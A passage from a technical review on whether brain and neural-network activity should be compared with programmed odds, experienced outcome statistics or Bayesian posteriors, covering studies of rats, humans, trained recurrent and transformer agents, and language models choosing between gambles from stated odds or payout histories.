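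The case for nominal values also assumes that the animals averaged over many outcomes. Jo and Jung's rats went to the spout faster and completed more trials when the tone predicted water with a higher probability. This behavior shows that they had learned roughly how the tones ranked, but it doesn't show how precise their estimates were. If a rat used a constant learning rate of 0.5, its effective sample size would be 3 and the limit for value would be 0.75, however long it trained. But much of the luck would average out over the 40 or so trials with each tone, because the rat's estimates would keep changing during the session. This averaging doesn't happen in an agent whose weights are frozen before the recording.

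In *Neural dynamics of reward probability coding*, Thomas, Vanni-Mercier and Dreher (2013) made the experienced and nominal outcome statistics match by design. People watched a series of slot machines, each for 20 trials in a row, and each machine paid out on exactly 0, 5, 10 or 15 of those trials. The researchers used magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity. In the eight people they analysed, the visual cortex responded about 155 milliseconds after the machine appeared, and this response grew with the probability of a payout.

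However, the observed frequencies in this design match the odds exactly only at the end of a block, and the researchers averaged the responses over the whole block. After five trials with a machine that pays out a quarter of the time, the observed payout frequency has a standard deviation of 0.17, compared with 0.19 for independent draws. The design therefore removes little of the random variation early in the block.

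### Values computed from each person's outcomes

A researcher can apply an update rule to the logged outcomes and regress brain activity on the resulting values instead of the programmed odds. Another common regressor is the prediction error, the difference between each reward and the value just before it. Both regressors require a learning rate, which the researcher usually estimates from the person's choices.

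Wilson and Niv (2015), in *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?*, worked out how much a wrong learning rate matters in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Suppose the activity equals β times the true regressor plus noise, but the researcher uses a different regressor. If both regressors have a standard deviation of 1, the estimated coefficient averages ρβ, where ρ is the correlation between them. The *t* statistic, which is the coefficient divided by its standard error, is approximately

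t = ρc√(T − 2) / √(1 + c²(1 − ρ²)).

Here T is the number of trials, and c is the contrast-to-noise ratio, β divided by the standard deviation of the noise. A wrong learning rate therefore does harm only to the extent that it lowers the correlation.

For a gamble with fixed odds, values computed with learning rates a and b have a correlation of

√(ab(2 − a)(2 − b)) / (a + b − ab)

in a long series of trials. If the true rate is 0.1 and the researcher uses 0.5, the correlation is 0.69. With 50 trials and a contrast-to-noise ratio of 1, the wrong regressor gives a *t* of 3.8 instead of 6.9, which is still highly significant. Prediction errors are even less sensitive. Their correlation is 0.92 in this example and cannot fall below 0.71 for any pair of learning rates, because every prediction error contains the reward itself.

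Wilson and Niv then reanalysed two published experiments with every learning rate from 0.01 to 1 in steps of 0.01. In the first, 16 people chose between stimuli, one of which paid 0 or 40 cents with equal probability. The learning rate had little effect on the results in the nucleus accumbens, a region that responds to prediction errors. For most participants, the log likelihood of the data, a measure of fit, changed by less than 2 between the best rate and the worst, which is too little to identify their learning rate.

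In the second experiment, the options' average payoffs drifted, and the researchers examined a region with a much stronger signal, with a contrast-to-noise ratio of 11 compared with 0.4 in the first experiment. Prediction errors were significant when the researchers used low learning rates and values were significant when they used higher ones, so the same region could appear to code either.

A nominal mean is the extreme case of a learning rate set too low. As the rate in the researcher's model approaches zero, the computed value responds less to single outcomes and stays closer to the long-run average. If the true rate is 0.1, values computed with a rate of 0.01 correlate at only 0.56 with the true ones, and the correlation falls towards zero as the model's rate does. A nominal regressor can therefore capture differences between gambles but not trial-to-trial changes in how the brain values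 a single gamble.

### Comparing groups with one learning rate

In *Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI*, Katahira and Toyama (2021) accept that a wrong learning rate seldom hides a signal, but show that it can change the signal's apparent size. This matters when researchers compare groups. Several studies had found weaker responses to prediction errors in people with depression, and some of them had used the same learning rate for patients and healthy people.

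Katahira and Toyama simulated 20 patients with a learning rate of 0.2 and 20 healthy people with a rate of 0.4. Brain activity followed prediction errors equally strongly in both groups, but the analysis used a rate of 0.3 for everyone. About half of such experiments would show a false significant difference between the groups, instead of the 5% expected by chance. If the analysis separated each prediction error into its two parts, the reward and the value, 99.9% would show a false difference in the response to value.

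Wilson and Niv's formulas explain why. Values learned at a higher rate vary more, so a regressor computed with too low a rate needs a larger coefficient to match them. In this example, the coefficient on value averages 0.77 for the patients and 1.17 for the healthy group, although the true coefficient is 1 for both.

Using each group's own learning rate removes this bias, but only if the update rule is right. In another simulation, the values of unchosen options faded over time, faster in one group than in the other. Leaving this forgetting out of the analysis produced a large false difference between the groups' responses to prediction errors, which disappeared when the model included forgetting. Katahira and Toyama also warn that the lack of a significant difference in learning rates between groups is not enough to justify using the same rate for both.

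Researchers can make the same mistake with artificial agents, even when they use nominal regressors. Suppose two agents encode their own estimates of the mean equally well, but one has a learning rate of 0.1 and the other 0.5. For the gambles in the main example of the theory section, luck limits R² on the nominal mean to 0.68 for the first agent and 0.25 for the second. A researcher could easily and wrongly conclude that the second agent represents value less clearly.

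### When the learner weighs gains and losses differently

A regressor computed from the right outcomes can still miss a signal if the learner combines those outcomes differently than the regressor does. In *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014) changed the update rule to apply a nonlinear function to each prediction error before updating the value. The function can shrink or enlarge errors, and can treat positive and negative ones differently.

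In the simplest version, negative errors count for more than positive ones. If they count twice as much and the learning rate is small, the estimated value of the running example settles near 0.53 instead of 1. A gamble that pays 2 or 0 with equal probability also has a mean of 1, but its estimated value settles near 0.67, while a sure payment of 1 is still valued at 1. The learner therefore gives riskier gambles lower values without computing a variance.

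A unit that codes these values will have a negative coefficient on variance. Unlike the negative coefficient that adaptive sampling produces, this one remains when the regression uses the experienced mean, because the agent values risky gambles below their average outcomes.

Shen and colleagues tested the risk-sensitive rule in an investment game. Thirty people each played 80 rounds of three decisions, investing between 0 and 3 euros per decision, and their investments determined which stock they saw next. The rule predicted their choices much better than standard learning did, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. Its values correlated negatively with fMRI activity in the striatum, cingulate cortex and insula. Values from the standard rule did not correlate with activity anywhere, even at a lenient threshold.

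A researcher who used only the standard rule would have reported that these regions do not represent learned value. However, a significant result for one model and a non-significant result for the other are weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference between them. The risk-sensitive model also predicted people's investments better, so its values may have correlated with brain activity partly because they tracked the size of the investment. The experiment supports the idea that the brain represents risk-adjusted value, but doesn't show that it represents variance separately.

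### Learned odds, stated odds and reported beliefs

Most of these studies examined either learned or stated odds. *Differentiable Neural Substrates for Learned and Described Value and Risk* (FitzGerald, Seymour and colleagues, 2010) compared the two in the same 17 people. Participants first learned about three cues with win probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. In the scanner, they chose between one of these cues and an option with a stated win probability.

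The risk of the learned option people chose correlated with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, and the risk of the described option with activity in the anterior insula. Direct comparisons confirmed a difference in the anterior cingulate and the left insula. Value showed a similar difference between learned and described options in other regions. FitzGerald and colleagues interpret this as different sensitivities within a shared network, not two separate systems. The task used nine described cues and only three learned ones, and the described cues were less familiar, but the researchers doubt that either difference explains the results.

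They also estimated each learned cue's subjective value from people's choices. In the pooled data, people treated the cue with a 0.1 chance of winning as equal to a stated chance of 0.23. For a prize worth 1, the variance is 0.18 at a probability of 0.23, twice the 0.09 at the nominal probability of 0.1. People may have misremembered the cue, or they may have judged the stated odds differently.

Researchers can also use what people have observed as the regressor. *Activity in Inferior Parietal and Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, an fMRI study that separated the probability of an event from its value, found higher activity in the angular gyrus and medial prefrontal cortex for stimuli that people had seen more often. This held whether there were 2, 5 or 10 different stimuli. The result suggests that the brain tracks experienced frequencies even when they are unrelated to reward. But a count rises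 as people see more draws, even if the frequency stays the same, so a signal that follows counts does not necessarily encode probability.

A person's reported estimate is the regressor closest to the estimate they hold. *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* (2026) describes an experiment in which people repeatedly estimated the probability that their environment had changed. These estimates and the revisions to them correlated with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum. Reports can also capture errors in judgement that don't appear in a log of outcomes. For example, people distort probabilities in a consistent way across many kinds of judgement, as Ren, Luo and Zhang (2021) note in *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*.

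### Slow drift can look like learning

Experienced regressors are prone to chance correlations with neural activity, a problem that nominal regressors can avoid. An experienced mean changes slowly because each new outcome shifts the average only a little. The firing rates of neurons also drift slowly, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the task. Two unrelated series that change slowly often rise or fall together for long stretches. A standard significance test greatly underestimates how often this happens by chance because it treats every trial as independent evidence.

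Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, argued that this problem undermined the well-known finding, reported in many studies, that some neurons in the striatum code action values, the expected rewards of particular actions. They simulated neurons whose firing rates followed a random walk, then regressed them on action values from a separate simulated learner. The standard analysis classified 42% of these neurons as action-value neurons, when about 10% would be expected by chance. It also classified 23% of neurons recorded from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats this way, although the action values came from a simulation unrelated to the rats. Adding more trials didn't fix the problem.

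One proposed test compares each neuron's fit to the values from its own session with its fit to values from other sessions. If drift alone produced the original fit, values from other sessions should fit about as well. In one set of recordings from the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, the share of neurons classified as action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6% under this test.

Their other solution was to use nominal values as regressors. The researcher assigns a cue to each set of odds, presents the cues in random order and analyses only the trials after learning. The nominal values then change unpredictably from trial to trial, so slow drift cannot track them. In simulations with 400 trials, this method detected 59% of true action-value neurons and kept false positives at the chance level. Random order was not enough when the regressors were learned values, because those still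 changed slowly. Jo and Jung played the tones in random order and used the programmed probabilities as regressors, so drift is an unlikely explanation for their risk neurons.

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied by reanalyzing their own recordings from the rat striatum, frontal cortex and hippocampus. They found a smaller problem when they matched the drift in their simulated neurons to their data. Ordinary regression gave slightly more than 10% false positives, where 5% was expected. They then applied several tests that correct for drift, and most still found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every region examined except the dorsolateral striatum. Comparison with other sessions found fewer of these neurons, but still more than chance in several regions, including parts of the striatum.

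Shin, Jang and colleagues also argue that comparing sessions may be too strict a test. In their experiments, the better option always changed sides when a new block of trials began, so values from different sessions tended to rise and fall together or in opposition. A true action-value neuron could therefore fit another session's values well. They make a good case that some value signals are real, but this doesn't justify counts based on the uncorrected test.

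Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein raised a second problem, which correcting for drift does not solve. They simulated an agent that adjusted its probability of choosing each action directly, without computing any values. Of the neurons that coded choice probability, 38% were misclassified as action-value neurons. Choice probability depends on which action has brought more reward, so it correlates with the values of both actions, and by chance only one of the two correlations may reach significance. Shin, Jang and colleagues found signals for action values and for the difference between them mixed in the same populations of neurons.

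### From brains to artificial agents

Neuroscientists rarely have an animal's complete history and must infer its learning rate from a limited number of choices. A researcher who trains an artificial agent can log every outcome, including those from before the recordings began. Katahira and Toyama's warning about missing components such as forgetting still applies to a trained recurrent network, because its update rule is unknown.

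Wilson and Niv's finding that a wrong learning rate matters little mostly does not carry over to agents, because it depends on noisy measurements. In a noise-free unit that codes only value, a regressor that correlates at 0.69 with the correct one gives an R² of 0.47, while the correct one gives 1. This difference is large enough that a researcher can find the agent's learning rate by comparing fits. Doing so is harder in a unit that also responds to other things, since those responses act as noise.

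Random drift is not a problem in a network with fixed weights and no internal memory, because the same input always produces the same activations. It can be a problem when the researcher records activations during training, because the weights change at the same time as the agent's experienced means. A recurrent network can have a similar problem within an episode if some of its units track elapsed time.

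Comparing activations with another session's record is more informative for agents than for animals, because a researcher can train many agents on the same gambles with separate random draws. The agents' records then have the same nominal statistics and differ only by chance. If an agent's activations fit its own record better than other agents' records, they must contain information about the outcomes it received beyond the programmed odds.

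Neurons that encode risk in rats or monkeys are weak evidence that a network trained to maximise average reward will have units that encode risk, because learning expected value doesn't require estimating the variance of rewards.

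## Probes of networks trained on tasks with known statistics

A researcher who trains a small network on simulated gambles knows the programmed odds and every outcome the network received, and can calculate the best possible estimate of the odds from those outcomes. A probe can target any of the three. The best estimate comes from Bayes' rule, with the distribution from which the researcher draws each new task's odds as the prior. The resulting posterior gives the probability of each possible set of odds after the outcomes so far.

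### Recurrent agents that match an ideal learner

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks on 14 tasks of 20 steps each. In ten tasks, the network predicted the next outcome of a random process, such as a coin with an unknown bias. The other four were two-armed bandits. Each episode had new odds, so the network had to learn them from the outcomes within that episode. The researchers compared each network with a Bayes-optimal agent, which makes the best possible use of the same outcomes. After training, the networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the Bayes-optimal agent.

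Matching behaviour doesn't show which statistic the network stores. If every bias of the coin is equally likely, the Bayes-optimal prediction is the posterior mean, which Laplace's rule gives as (heads + 1)/(draws + 2). After two tails this is 0.25, while the observed frequency of heads is 0. But over a whole episode, the candidate statistics are hard to tell apart. If a unit coded the posterior mean exactly and a researcher pooled its activations after each of the 20 draws, the observed frequency would explain 94% of their variation and the true bias 78%. With activations from only one point in the episode, such as after the tenth draw, the observed frequency would explain all the variation, because the posterior mean is then a linear function of the frequency.

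Mikulik and colleagues therefore used a stricter test than decoding. The ideal agent for the coin task needs to store only the numbers of heads and tails. The researchers trained a small network to translate the recurrent agent's internal state into the ideal agent's state, and another to do the reverse. They measured the error in each translated state and checked whether the receiving agent, given that state, produced the same output as the original agent.

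Translating from the recurrent agent to the ideal one worked well on both measures, but the reverse translation often gave the wrong output. The researchers suspect that the recurrent network preserves the order of outcomes even though the task doesn't require it. The ideal agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads. If the network is in a different state after each sequence, no translation can map the single ideal state to both.

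In the bandit tasks, the error in the translated state was often no lower after training than before. The suggested explanation is that an untrained recurrent network with many units already reaches a different state after almost every history, so a flexible enough decoder can recover any statistic of the history even though the network has learned nothing.

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, also proposed that such agents store a belief about the task they face, but tested the idea only through behaviour. One agent kept its memory between pulls of a two-armed bandit. The other lost its memory after every pull, but was told which arm was better from the second pull onwards. Both averaged 9.5 points out of 10. The task was too simple to separate the regressors. One arm always gave a reward of 1 and the other 0, so after a single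 pull the chosen arm's experienced mean, its programmed mean and the correct belief about it were all equal.

### Agents that learn to predict their rewards

Changing the training signal can bring a network's internal representation closer to the Bayes-optimal one. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, trained two kinds of recurrent agent. Both had 256 recurrent units feeding a narrow layer (eight units in the two-armed bandits), from which the agent chose its actions. The standard agent learned only from reward. In the predictive agent, the recurrent part learned to predict the next observation and reward, and reward trained only the part that chose actions.

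In a two-armed bandit task with 40 pulls, the ideal state consists of four counts: the pulls and wins for each arm. Both agents earned close to the best possible reward. In the translation test, the predictive agent's narrow layer matched the counts best overall. The standard agent's narrow layer was the same size but matched them less well, so compression alone doesn't explain the result.

Even before training, the networks' recurrent layers translated accurately into the four counts. Kuo and colleagues take this as evidence that decoding alone cannot establish that two representations are equivalent. The reverse translation, from the counts to the recurrent layers, remained poor even after training, so a researcher who probed only those layers could decode the counts well and miss how much else the layers contained.

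The researchers also let the reward signal train the recurrent part of the predictive agent. They report no further improvement and attribute the better code to prediction. In the two-armed bandit, though, all four measures of mismatch fell slightly with the extra signal, so reward may have helped a little there.

Counts of wins and losses are the right summary only when payout probabilities stay fixed. In another task, each arm had a 10% chance at every step of switching between a good state, which paid out with probability 0.9, and a bad state, which paid out with probability 0.1. If an agent starts with no knowledge of an arm's state and pulls it twice, the ideal estimate of the next payout probability is 0.40 after a win and then a loss, and 0.60 after a loss and then a win. The observed frequency is 0.5 in both cases, and the programmed probability is either 0.9 or 0.1, so neither is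 the right regressor for an ideal agent. In one version, an arm had a 50% chance of switching at every step, so its past outcomes did not help predict the next one and the ideal estimate was always 0.5.

An agent can also learn about one gamble from another. Kuo and colleagues built a bandit with ten ordinary arms, one of which paid 5 while the rest paid 1. An eleventh arm paid a tenth of the best arm's number, so a payout of 0.3 meant that arm 3 was best. An agent that uses this information should value arm 3 at 5 before pulling it. It has no experienced mean for that arm, so the nominal mean is the right regressor. Only the predictive agent learned the best strategy. The standard agent learned to pull the informative arm first but used its payout inconsistently.

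### Sample means and variances in transformers

Most language models are transformers, networks that compute the activations at each position in a sequence by combining information from other positions, using weights called attention. Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, trained three-layer transformers to predict the next item in 500-item sequences. In one task, the items came from a normal distribution whose mean and variance differed between sequences, and the network received only the items, not the mean or variance.

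The researchers then trained linear probes on 3,000 further sequences and tested them on another 1,000. The probes recovered the sufficient statistics, which for this task describe the average and spread of the items. They also recovered the moments of the posterior, although a nonlinear probe fit the higher moments better. The results held for sequences whose means averaged 5, even though the means in training had averaged 1.

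This is the closest these studies come to finding a learned code for variance. Zhang and colleagues point out that the network could do its task by predicting the average of the items so far, so variance was not directly useful. They see its presence as support for the idea that the network infers the full sufficient statistic. But the study did not test an untrained network, which might also have contained recoverable information about variance.

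One check tested whether the network had memorised the sequence. From the activations at the tenth item, a probe recovered that item perfectly but the previous nine only roughly, while another probe recovered the mean and standard deviation of all ten. This makes perfect storage of the items unlikely. However, an untrained network that averages its inputs could still produce a similar pattern, because averaging would also preserve the mean and blur the individual items.

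Sequences of 500 items also make it hard to separate nominal from experienced statistics. In a coin-flip version of the task, the prior on the bias carried as much weight as ten flips. The observed frequency after 500 flips therefore explains 500/510, or 98%, of the variation in the true bias. After ten flips it would explain only 50%, so short sequences are much better for separating the two.

Another task was used to compare several probe targets on the same activations. Its symbols came from a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states, each producing visible symbols with its own probabilities. Using the activations after the latest symbol, a probe identified the next hidden state with 90.8% accuracy when its target was the posterior given the symbols so far. Accuracy was 59.8% when the target was the next state on the most likely path through the whole sequence.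 Much of this gap arises because the path also depends on symbols the network had not yet received. With activations from one symbol later, accuracy on the path rose to 80.8%. A probe can therefore score poorly on a target because the researcher recorded the activations before the relevant outcome arrived.

### Observed frequencies that fade with depth

A network may compute a frequency in its early layers and discard it once it has an estimate. Teh, Jabbour and Polyanskiy (2025), in *Solving Empirical Bayes via Transformers*, studied a task in which this could happen. An example is estimating the hidden scoring rates of 512 hockey players from the number of goals each scores, which varies randomly around that player's rate. In an empirical Bayes problem the prior is unknown, so the estimator has to learn about it from the other players' goals.

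Robbins's classical method estimates the rate of a player with *x* goals as

(*x* + 1) × (number of players with *x* + 1 goals) / (number of players with *x* goals).

If 100 players scored twice and 60 scored three times, the estimated rate for a player with two goals is 3 × 60/100, or 1.8. Another method finds the distribution of rates that makes the observed scores most likely, then uses that distribution as the prior.

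Teh and colleagues trained transformers of 18 and 24 layers on simulated data, with the true rates as labels. These labels are nominal values, but a network that minimises squared error on them should learn the posterior mean, called the Bayes estimator, because it is the most accurate prediction that the observed scores allow.

The researchers then probed every layer for three quantities: the score, how many players had that score, and the probability of that score as estimated by the second method. The score was easy to recover at every layer, but the other two became harder to recover in later layers. Teh and colleagues conclude that the network is learning the Bayes estimator and doesn't work like either classical method.

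The evidence for this conclusion is indirect, because the Bayes estimator was not one of the probe's targets. A network that used Robbins's formula could also stop representing the frequencies in its later layers, since it no longer needs them after computing the ratio. Probing each layer for the Bayes estimate and for the outputs of both classical methods would test the claim more directly. The fall in decodability still matters, because a researcher who probed only the last layers might wrongly conclude that the network had never represented observed frequencies.

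### What an untrained network already contains

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether training is responsible for what a probe finds. The study trained two-layer transformers to predict symbols from hidden Markov models with four states. Each model was known exactly, so Bayes' rule gave the correct probability of every hidden state at each step. The study trained five networks at each of three difficulty levels, which differed in how clearly the symbols revealed the state. All 15 networks predicted nearly as well as the ideal predictor.

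Linear probes recovered the exact beliefs with a held-out R² of 0.925 at the easy level, 0.849 at medium and 0.777 at hard. X repeated the analysis with an untrained network of the same design, and with a probe that received only the last four symbols instead of activations. The table gives the mismatch between decoded and correct beliefs as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

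| Difficulty | R², trained network | Mismatch, trained | Mismatch, untrained | Mismatch, last four symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.925 | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Medium | 0.849 | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Hard | 0.777 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

Training gave no reliable advantage, and the last four symbols did at least as well as the activations. The hidden state changed often, so recent symbols held most of the useful information. Without the two baselines, an R² of 0.925 would have looked like strong evidence that the network had learned to track beliefs.

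Training mattered on other tests. X grouped the activations into four clusters, one for each hidden state, and used the movements between clusters to estimate the transition probabilities between states. At the medium level, the estimate's error was 0.221 for trained networks, 0.271 for untrained ones and 0.359 for random labels. At the easy level, trained and untrained networks did about equally well. Swapping in activations from a different cluster also changed a trained network's predictions more than swapping within a cluster, although this effect almost disappeared at the hard level. The study used small networks that predict symbols, not agents that seek rewards, but the same baselines would be just as easy to run on an agent.

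Untrained-network controls are especially important for experienced statistics. In an untrained transformer with small random weights, attention is roughly equal across the positions it covers, so the activations contain roughly an average of the inputs so far. If those inputs are payoffs, the average is the experienced mean. An untrained recurrent network tends to retain recent inputs more strongly than older ones, so its state resembles a recency-weighted mean. A linear probe might therefore find either quantity in a network that has learned nothing about gambles.

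Experienced variance takes a little more computation because it depends on squared payoffs. But if each payoff has its own input symbol, the averaged inputs contain the observed frequency of every payoff. The average squared payoff is a linear function of those frequencies, and a nonlinear probe could easily subtract the squared mean to get the variance. If a probe scores high on an untrained network, decoding the quantity is no evidence of learning, though a trained network may still use it.

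### Histories that should be equivalent

In a bandit with fixed odds and payouts of 1 or 0, the numbers of pulls and wins for each arm are a sufficient statistic, so an ideal agent should act the same way after any two histories with the same counts. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this in decision-pretrained transformers. These networks learn from many bandit histories, each labelled with the best arm, and then choose arms in new bandits without changing their weights. In theory, a flexible enough network trained on enough data should choose each arm with a probability equal to the posterior probability that the arm is the best.

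Chen and colleagues sorted each history with the lowest rewards first. In a separate test, for bandits with continuous rewards, they replaced each arm's rewards with new ones scattered around the same average. Both changes preserve the sufficient statistic. They compared the networks' action probabilities before and after each change in 5,000 simulated bandits. Across three types of bandit and histories of 25 to 500 pulls, the difference was significant in all 56 tests (largest p-value about 0.0002).

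These tests are strong evidence against exact Bayesian behaviour, but they provide little information about the size of the differences, because with 5,000 bandits even a small average difference can be highly statistically significant. One variant of the network failed every test of this kind even though it earned rewards close to those of Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws possible odds from the posterior and picks the best arm under them.

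Sorted histories are also very unusual. Of the roughly 126 trillion ways to order 25 wins and 25 losses, only one puts all the losses first. Training almost certainly included nothing like it, so the networks may respond less to order in ordinary histories. Random reshuffling would be a more natural check, but this test's average difference would then be zero by symmetry, so a researcher could measure the average absolute difference instead.

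Chen and colleagues also built networks that could not respond to the order of rewards. Sorting the rewards did not change these networks' action probabilities, but replacing them did, at every length tested. Some feature of the rewards other than order must therefore have affected the choices, possibly their spread. All arms in this task had the same known variance, so an ideal agent would ignore the spread. A regression on nominal variance could not detect any response to spread, because nominal variance was constant. Experienced variance would be the natural regressor to try.

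The study examined choices rather than activations. A network could encode the counts exactly and still use them badly, or combine them with other information before choosing. However, the results mean that researchers cannot assume a trained network's behaviour depends only on the counts of wins and pulls.

### Comparing histories to separate the regressors

The best regressor depends on the task and the network. It may be a pair of counts, an observed frequency, a posterior mean or a summary that depends on the order of outcomes. A few well-chosen outcome histories can distinguish these candidates. The table assumes a gamble that pays 1 or 0, with every win probability equally likely beforehand. The recency-weighted estimate uses the standard update rule with a learning rate of 0.5 and a starting value of 0.5.

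| History | Wins and draws | Observed frequency | Posterior mean | Recency-weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two losses | 0 of 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Twenty losses | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Two losses, then two wins | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| Two wins, then two losses | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| A loss then a win, ten times over | 10 of 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

A unit that codes observed frequency has the same activation after two losses as after twenty, while the activation of a unit that codes the posterior mean differs. The third and fourth histories differ only in order. The last history has the same frequency as those two but five times as many draws, so comparing it with them can reveal whether a unit codes counts. The programmed probability could be 0.3 in every row. Once the researcher has fixed the histories, it no longer affects what the network receives,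 and the conditional-independence argument applies.

### Uncertainty about value can look like risk

The number of draws matters for another reason. A bandit agent should be more willing to explore an arm whose value is uncertain, and this uncertainty is different from the risk of a single payout. For the gambles in the table, if *m* is the posterior mean after *n* draws, the predicted variance of the next payout is *m*(1 − *m*). The posterior variance of the win probability is

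*m*(1 − *m*) / (*n* + 3).

After one win in two draws, the predicted payout variance is 0.25 and the uncertainty is 0.05. After ten wins in 20, the payout variance is still 0.25, but the uncertainty is only 0.011. If a researcher compares only gambles with the same number of draws, payout variance and uncertainty are exactly proportional, and a unit that codes uncertainty will look like a risk unit. Adaptive sampling also links uncertainty to value, because an agent pulls its preferred arms more often and so tends to have lower uncertainty for arms with higher estimated values.

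The tasks in these studies were mostly unsuitable for finding a code for risk. In a gamble that pays 1 or 0, the mean determines the variance. The continuous-reward bandits in Mikulik et al. and Chen et al. had a fixed variance. Zhang et al. varied the mean and variance separately, but their network predicted sequences and made no choices.

No published study appears to have compared nominal with experienced variance or skewness in a probe of a reinforcement-learning agent, distributional or otherwise. Distributional agents would be convenient to start with, because a researcher can calculate the variance from their output without training a probe. If such an agent trains repeatedly on only the record of 20 draws with three wins, and weights each draw equally, that variance should be close to the experienced 12.75 rather than the nominal 9.

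## Language models that learn gambles from a history of outcomes

A language model's prompt can state a gamble's odds or list past payouts from which the model can estimate them. Researchers can therefore study the same network in both conditions of the human description–experience experiments without changing its weights.

### Choices from stated odds and from payout histories

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 language models three pairs of gambles, each presented as stated odds and as lists of payouts. They call the difference in choices between the two formats the description–history gap. The models read completed lists and did not choose what to sample, which rules out the hot stove effect.

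Each history contained 20 or 100 payouts, which the researchers drew at random from the programmed odds, using four seeds for each length. They also presented every pair of gambles as losses, in both orders, and with three different instructions about explaining the choice. This made 324 questions per model, and they asked each question ten times. A group of 360 people chose between the same gambles.

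The benchmark was a risk-neutral chooser that always takes the option with the higher expected payoff. Across all questions, the choices of three reasoning models from 2025 (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated with this benchmark at 0.86 to 1. The correlations for conversational models of the same generation were below 0.5.

All of these models moved away from the benchmark when they read histories. The shift was moderate for the reasoning models and large for the conversational ones. People moved slightly towards the benchmark.

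Ge and colleagues also fitted prospect theory to the choices, with a parameter β for decisiveness. The chance of choosing the better option is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the difference in subjective value on a scale that sets the largest payoff to 1. The table shows this chance for d = 0.1, calculated from the fitted values of β for gains.

| | Kind of model | Odds stated | History |
|---|---|---|---|
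| GPT-5.1 | reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | conversational | 100% | 75% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | conversational | 100% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | conversational | 94% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 | conversational | 100% | 50% |
| People | – | 100% | 67% |

These fits are only a rough description, because three pairs of gambles cannot determine four parameters. For GPT-5.1 with stated odds, the published estimate of the exponent on payoffs is 0.87, outside its 95% confidence interval of 1.28 to 1.35. GPT-4.1 also showed the opposite pattern for losses, choosing nearly at random with stated odds and decisively with histories.

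Smaller open models had large gaps, even those trained for reasoning. But versions trained for mathematical reasoning were generally closer to the benchmark than conversational versions from the same family.

### Scoring the histories

Ge and colleagues do not say whether they used the programmed odds or the observed frequencies to score choices from histories. The difference could matter a great deal because two of the three pairs are nearly tied. The last two columns below show how often the worse option would have the higher observed average, assuming independent draws for each option.

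| Option with higher mean | Other option | Misleading histories, 20 payouts | Misleading histories, 100 payouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (probability 0.33) | 96 (0.34) | 46% | 47% |
| 5,000 (0.8) | 3,500 for sure | 9% | under 1% |
| 4 (0.2) | 7 (0.1) | 41% | 35% |

A model that always chose the higher observed average would therefore disagree with the programmed odds on about 30% of histories. Histories made up eight-ninths of the questions, so its overall correlation with a nominal benchmark would be only about 0.45. The reasoning models had much higher correlations, so the benchmark probably used the observed frequencies. If so, the gap comes from how the models handle histories rather than from sampling error.

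The conversational models were also closer to the benchmark with 100 payouts than with 20, so the length of the histories was probably not the problem.

### Repeated choice in small models from 2024

In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash choose between two options 100 times. After each choice, the agent saw the payoffs of both options, which limits the hot stove effect. Past outcomes were presented in one of two formats, either as earlier messages in a conversation or as a complete record repeated in every new prompt. They ran 40 agents per model and format on each of four tasks, and compared them with 110 people.

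In the two tasks with rare events, option A always paid 0. In task 1, option B paid 1 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise, for a mean of −0.1. Task 2 reversed the signs, so B had a mean of 0.1. The researchers also compared the choices in all four tasks with three simple rules.

| | Gemini, full record | Gemini, conversation | GPT, full record | GPT, conversation | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
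| Chose B in task 1 | 74% | 85% | 90% | 82% | 71% |
| Chose B in task 2 | 16% | 14% | 33% | 49% | 28% |
| Matched "choose what paid more last time" | 84% | 91% | 82% | 78% | 67% |
| Matched "choose the higher average so far" | 67% | 57% | 61% | 51% | 65% |
| Matched "repeat after a gain, otherwise switch" | 62% | 76% | 71% | 88% | 50% |

Like people, the models mostly chose as if the rare event mattered less than its programmed probability implies. This alone is weak evidence of a bias, because in task 1 B's observed average is still positive after 100 trials in 45% of records. The comparison with the average rule is more informative, because in task 1 that rule matched only 43% to 56% of the models' choices, while the last outcome matched 81% to 98%.

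After a loss of 10, the models mostly avoided B on the next trial, but this effect had almost disappeared one trial later. Following only the last outcome is the same as using the update rule with a learning rate of 1, which gives an effective sample size of 1. Neither the nominal mean nor the experienced mean would therefore predict the models' choices well.
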